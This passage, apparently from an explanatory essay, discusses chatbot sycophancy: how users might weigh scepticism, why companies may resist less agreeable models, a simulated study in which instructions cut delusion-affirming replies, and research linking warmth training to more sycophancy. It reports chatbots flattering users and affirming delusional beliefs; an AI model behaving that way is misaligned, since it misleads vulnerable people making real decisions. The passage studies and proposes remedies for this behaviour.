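When most agreeable answers are true, scepticism can lead people to reject more true answers than false ones. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user 100 times and is right in 80 cases. If she can tell true from false as well as the average participant in Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment, moving her threshold for accepting an answer to zero would help her catch about two more of the 20 errors, but she would also reject about seven more of the 80 true answers. If she checks the answers she doubts instead of rejecting them, she loses only time. Suspicion is therefore most useful as a reason to check, and she can save it for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences.

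Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious about these remedies. People rated the most accurate chatbot lowest in Naveed and Fain's experiment, and Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them. Lee doubts that companies will make a chatbot their default if users like it less, but gives an example of how a company could reduce some of the worst agreement at little cost. De la Rosa and Madisetti ran 1,280 simulated conversations in which eight models talked to users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8 percent, and by 77 percent when the models also had to check their own replies first. No real patients took part, so the effect on people is unknown.

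Some people want affirmation and may benefit from it. On the Reddit forum that Noshin and colleagues studied, some users defended ChatGPT's supportive replies by comparing them to established psychotherapy methods. Only about 1.3 percent of discussions there mentioned sycophancy damaging trust. Dubois and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of rewritten questions when they explicitly want reassurance.

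But people who want comfort may also be making decisions. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 17.8 percent of the 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counselling said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. Training a model to be warmer can also make it less reliable. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after this training, on questions with and without a user's wrong belief, to isolate the errors caused by agreeing with the user.

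A chatbot can comfort someone without endorsing their beliefs. Cinoo Lee, one of Cheng's co-authors, described to O'Brien an AI that validates how a user feels and then asks what the other person might be feeling. If a woman is hurt that her sister missed her birthday, the chatbot can acknowledge that she is hurt without agreeing that her sister did it on purpose.
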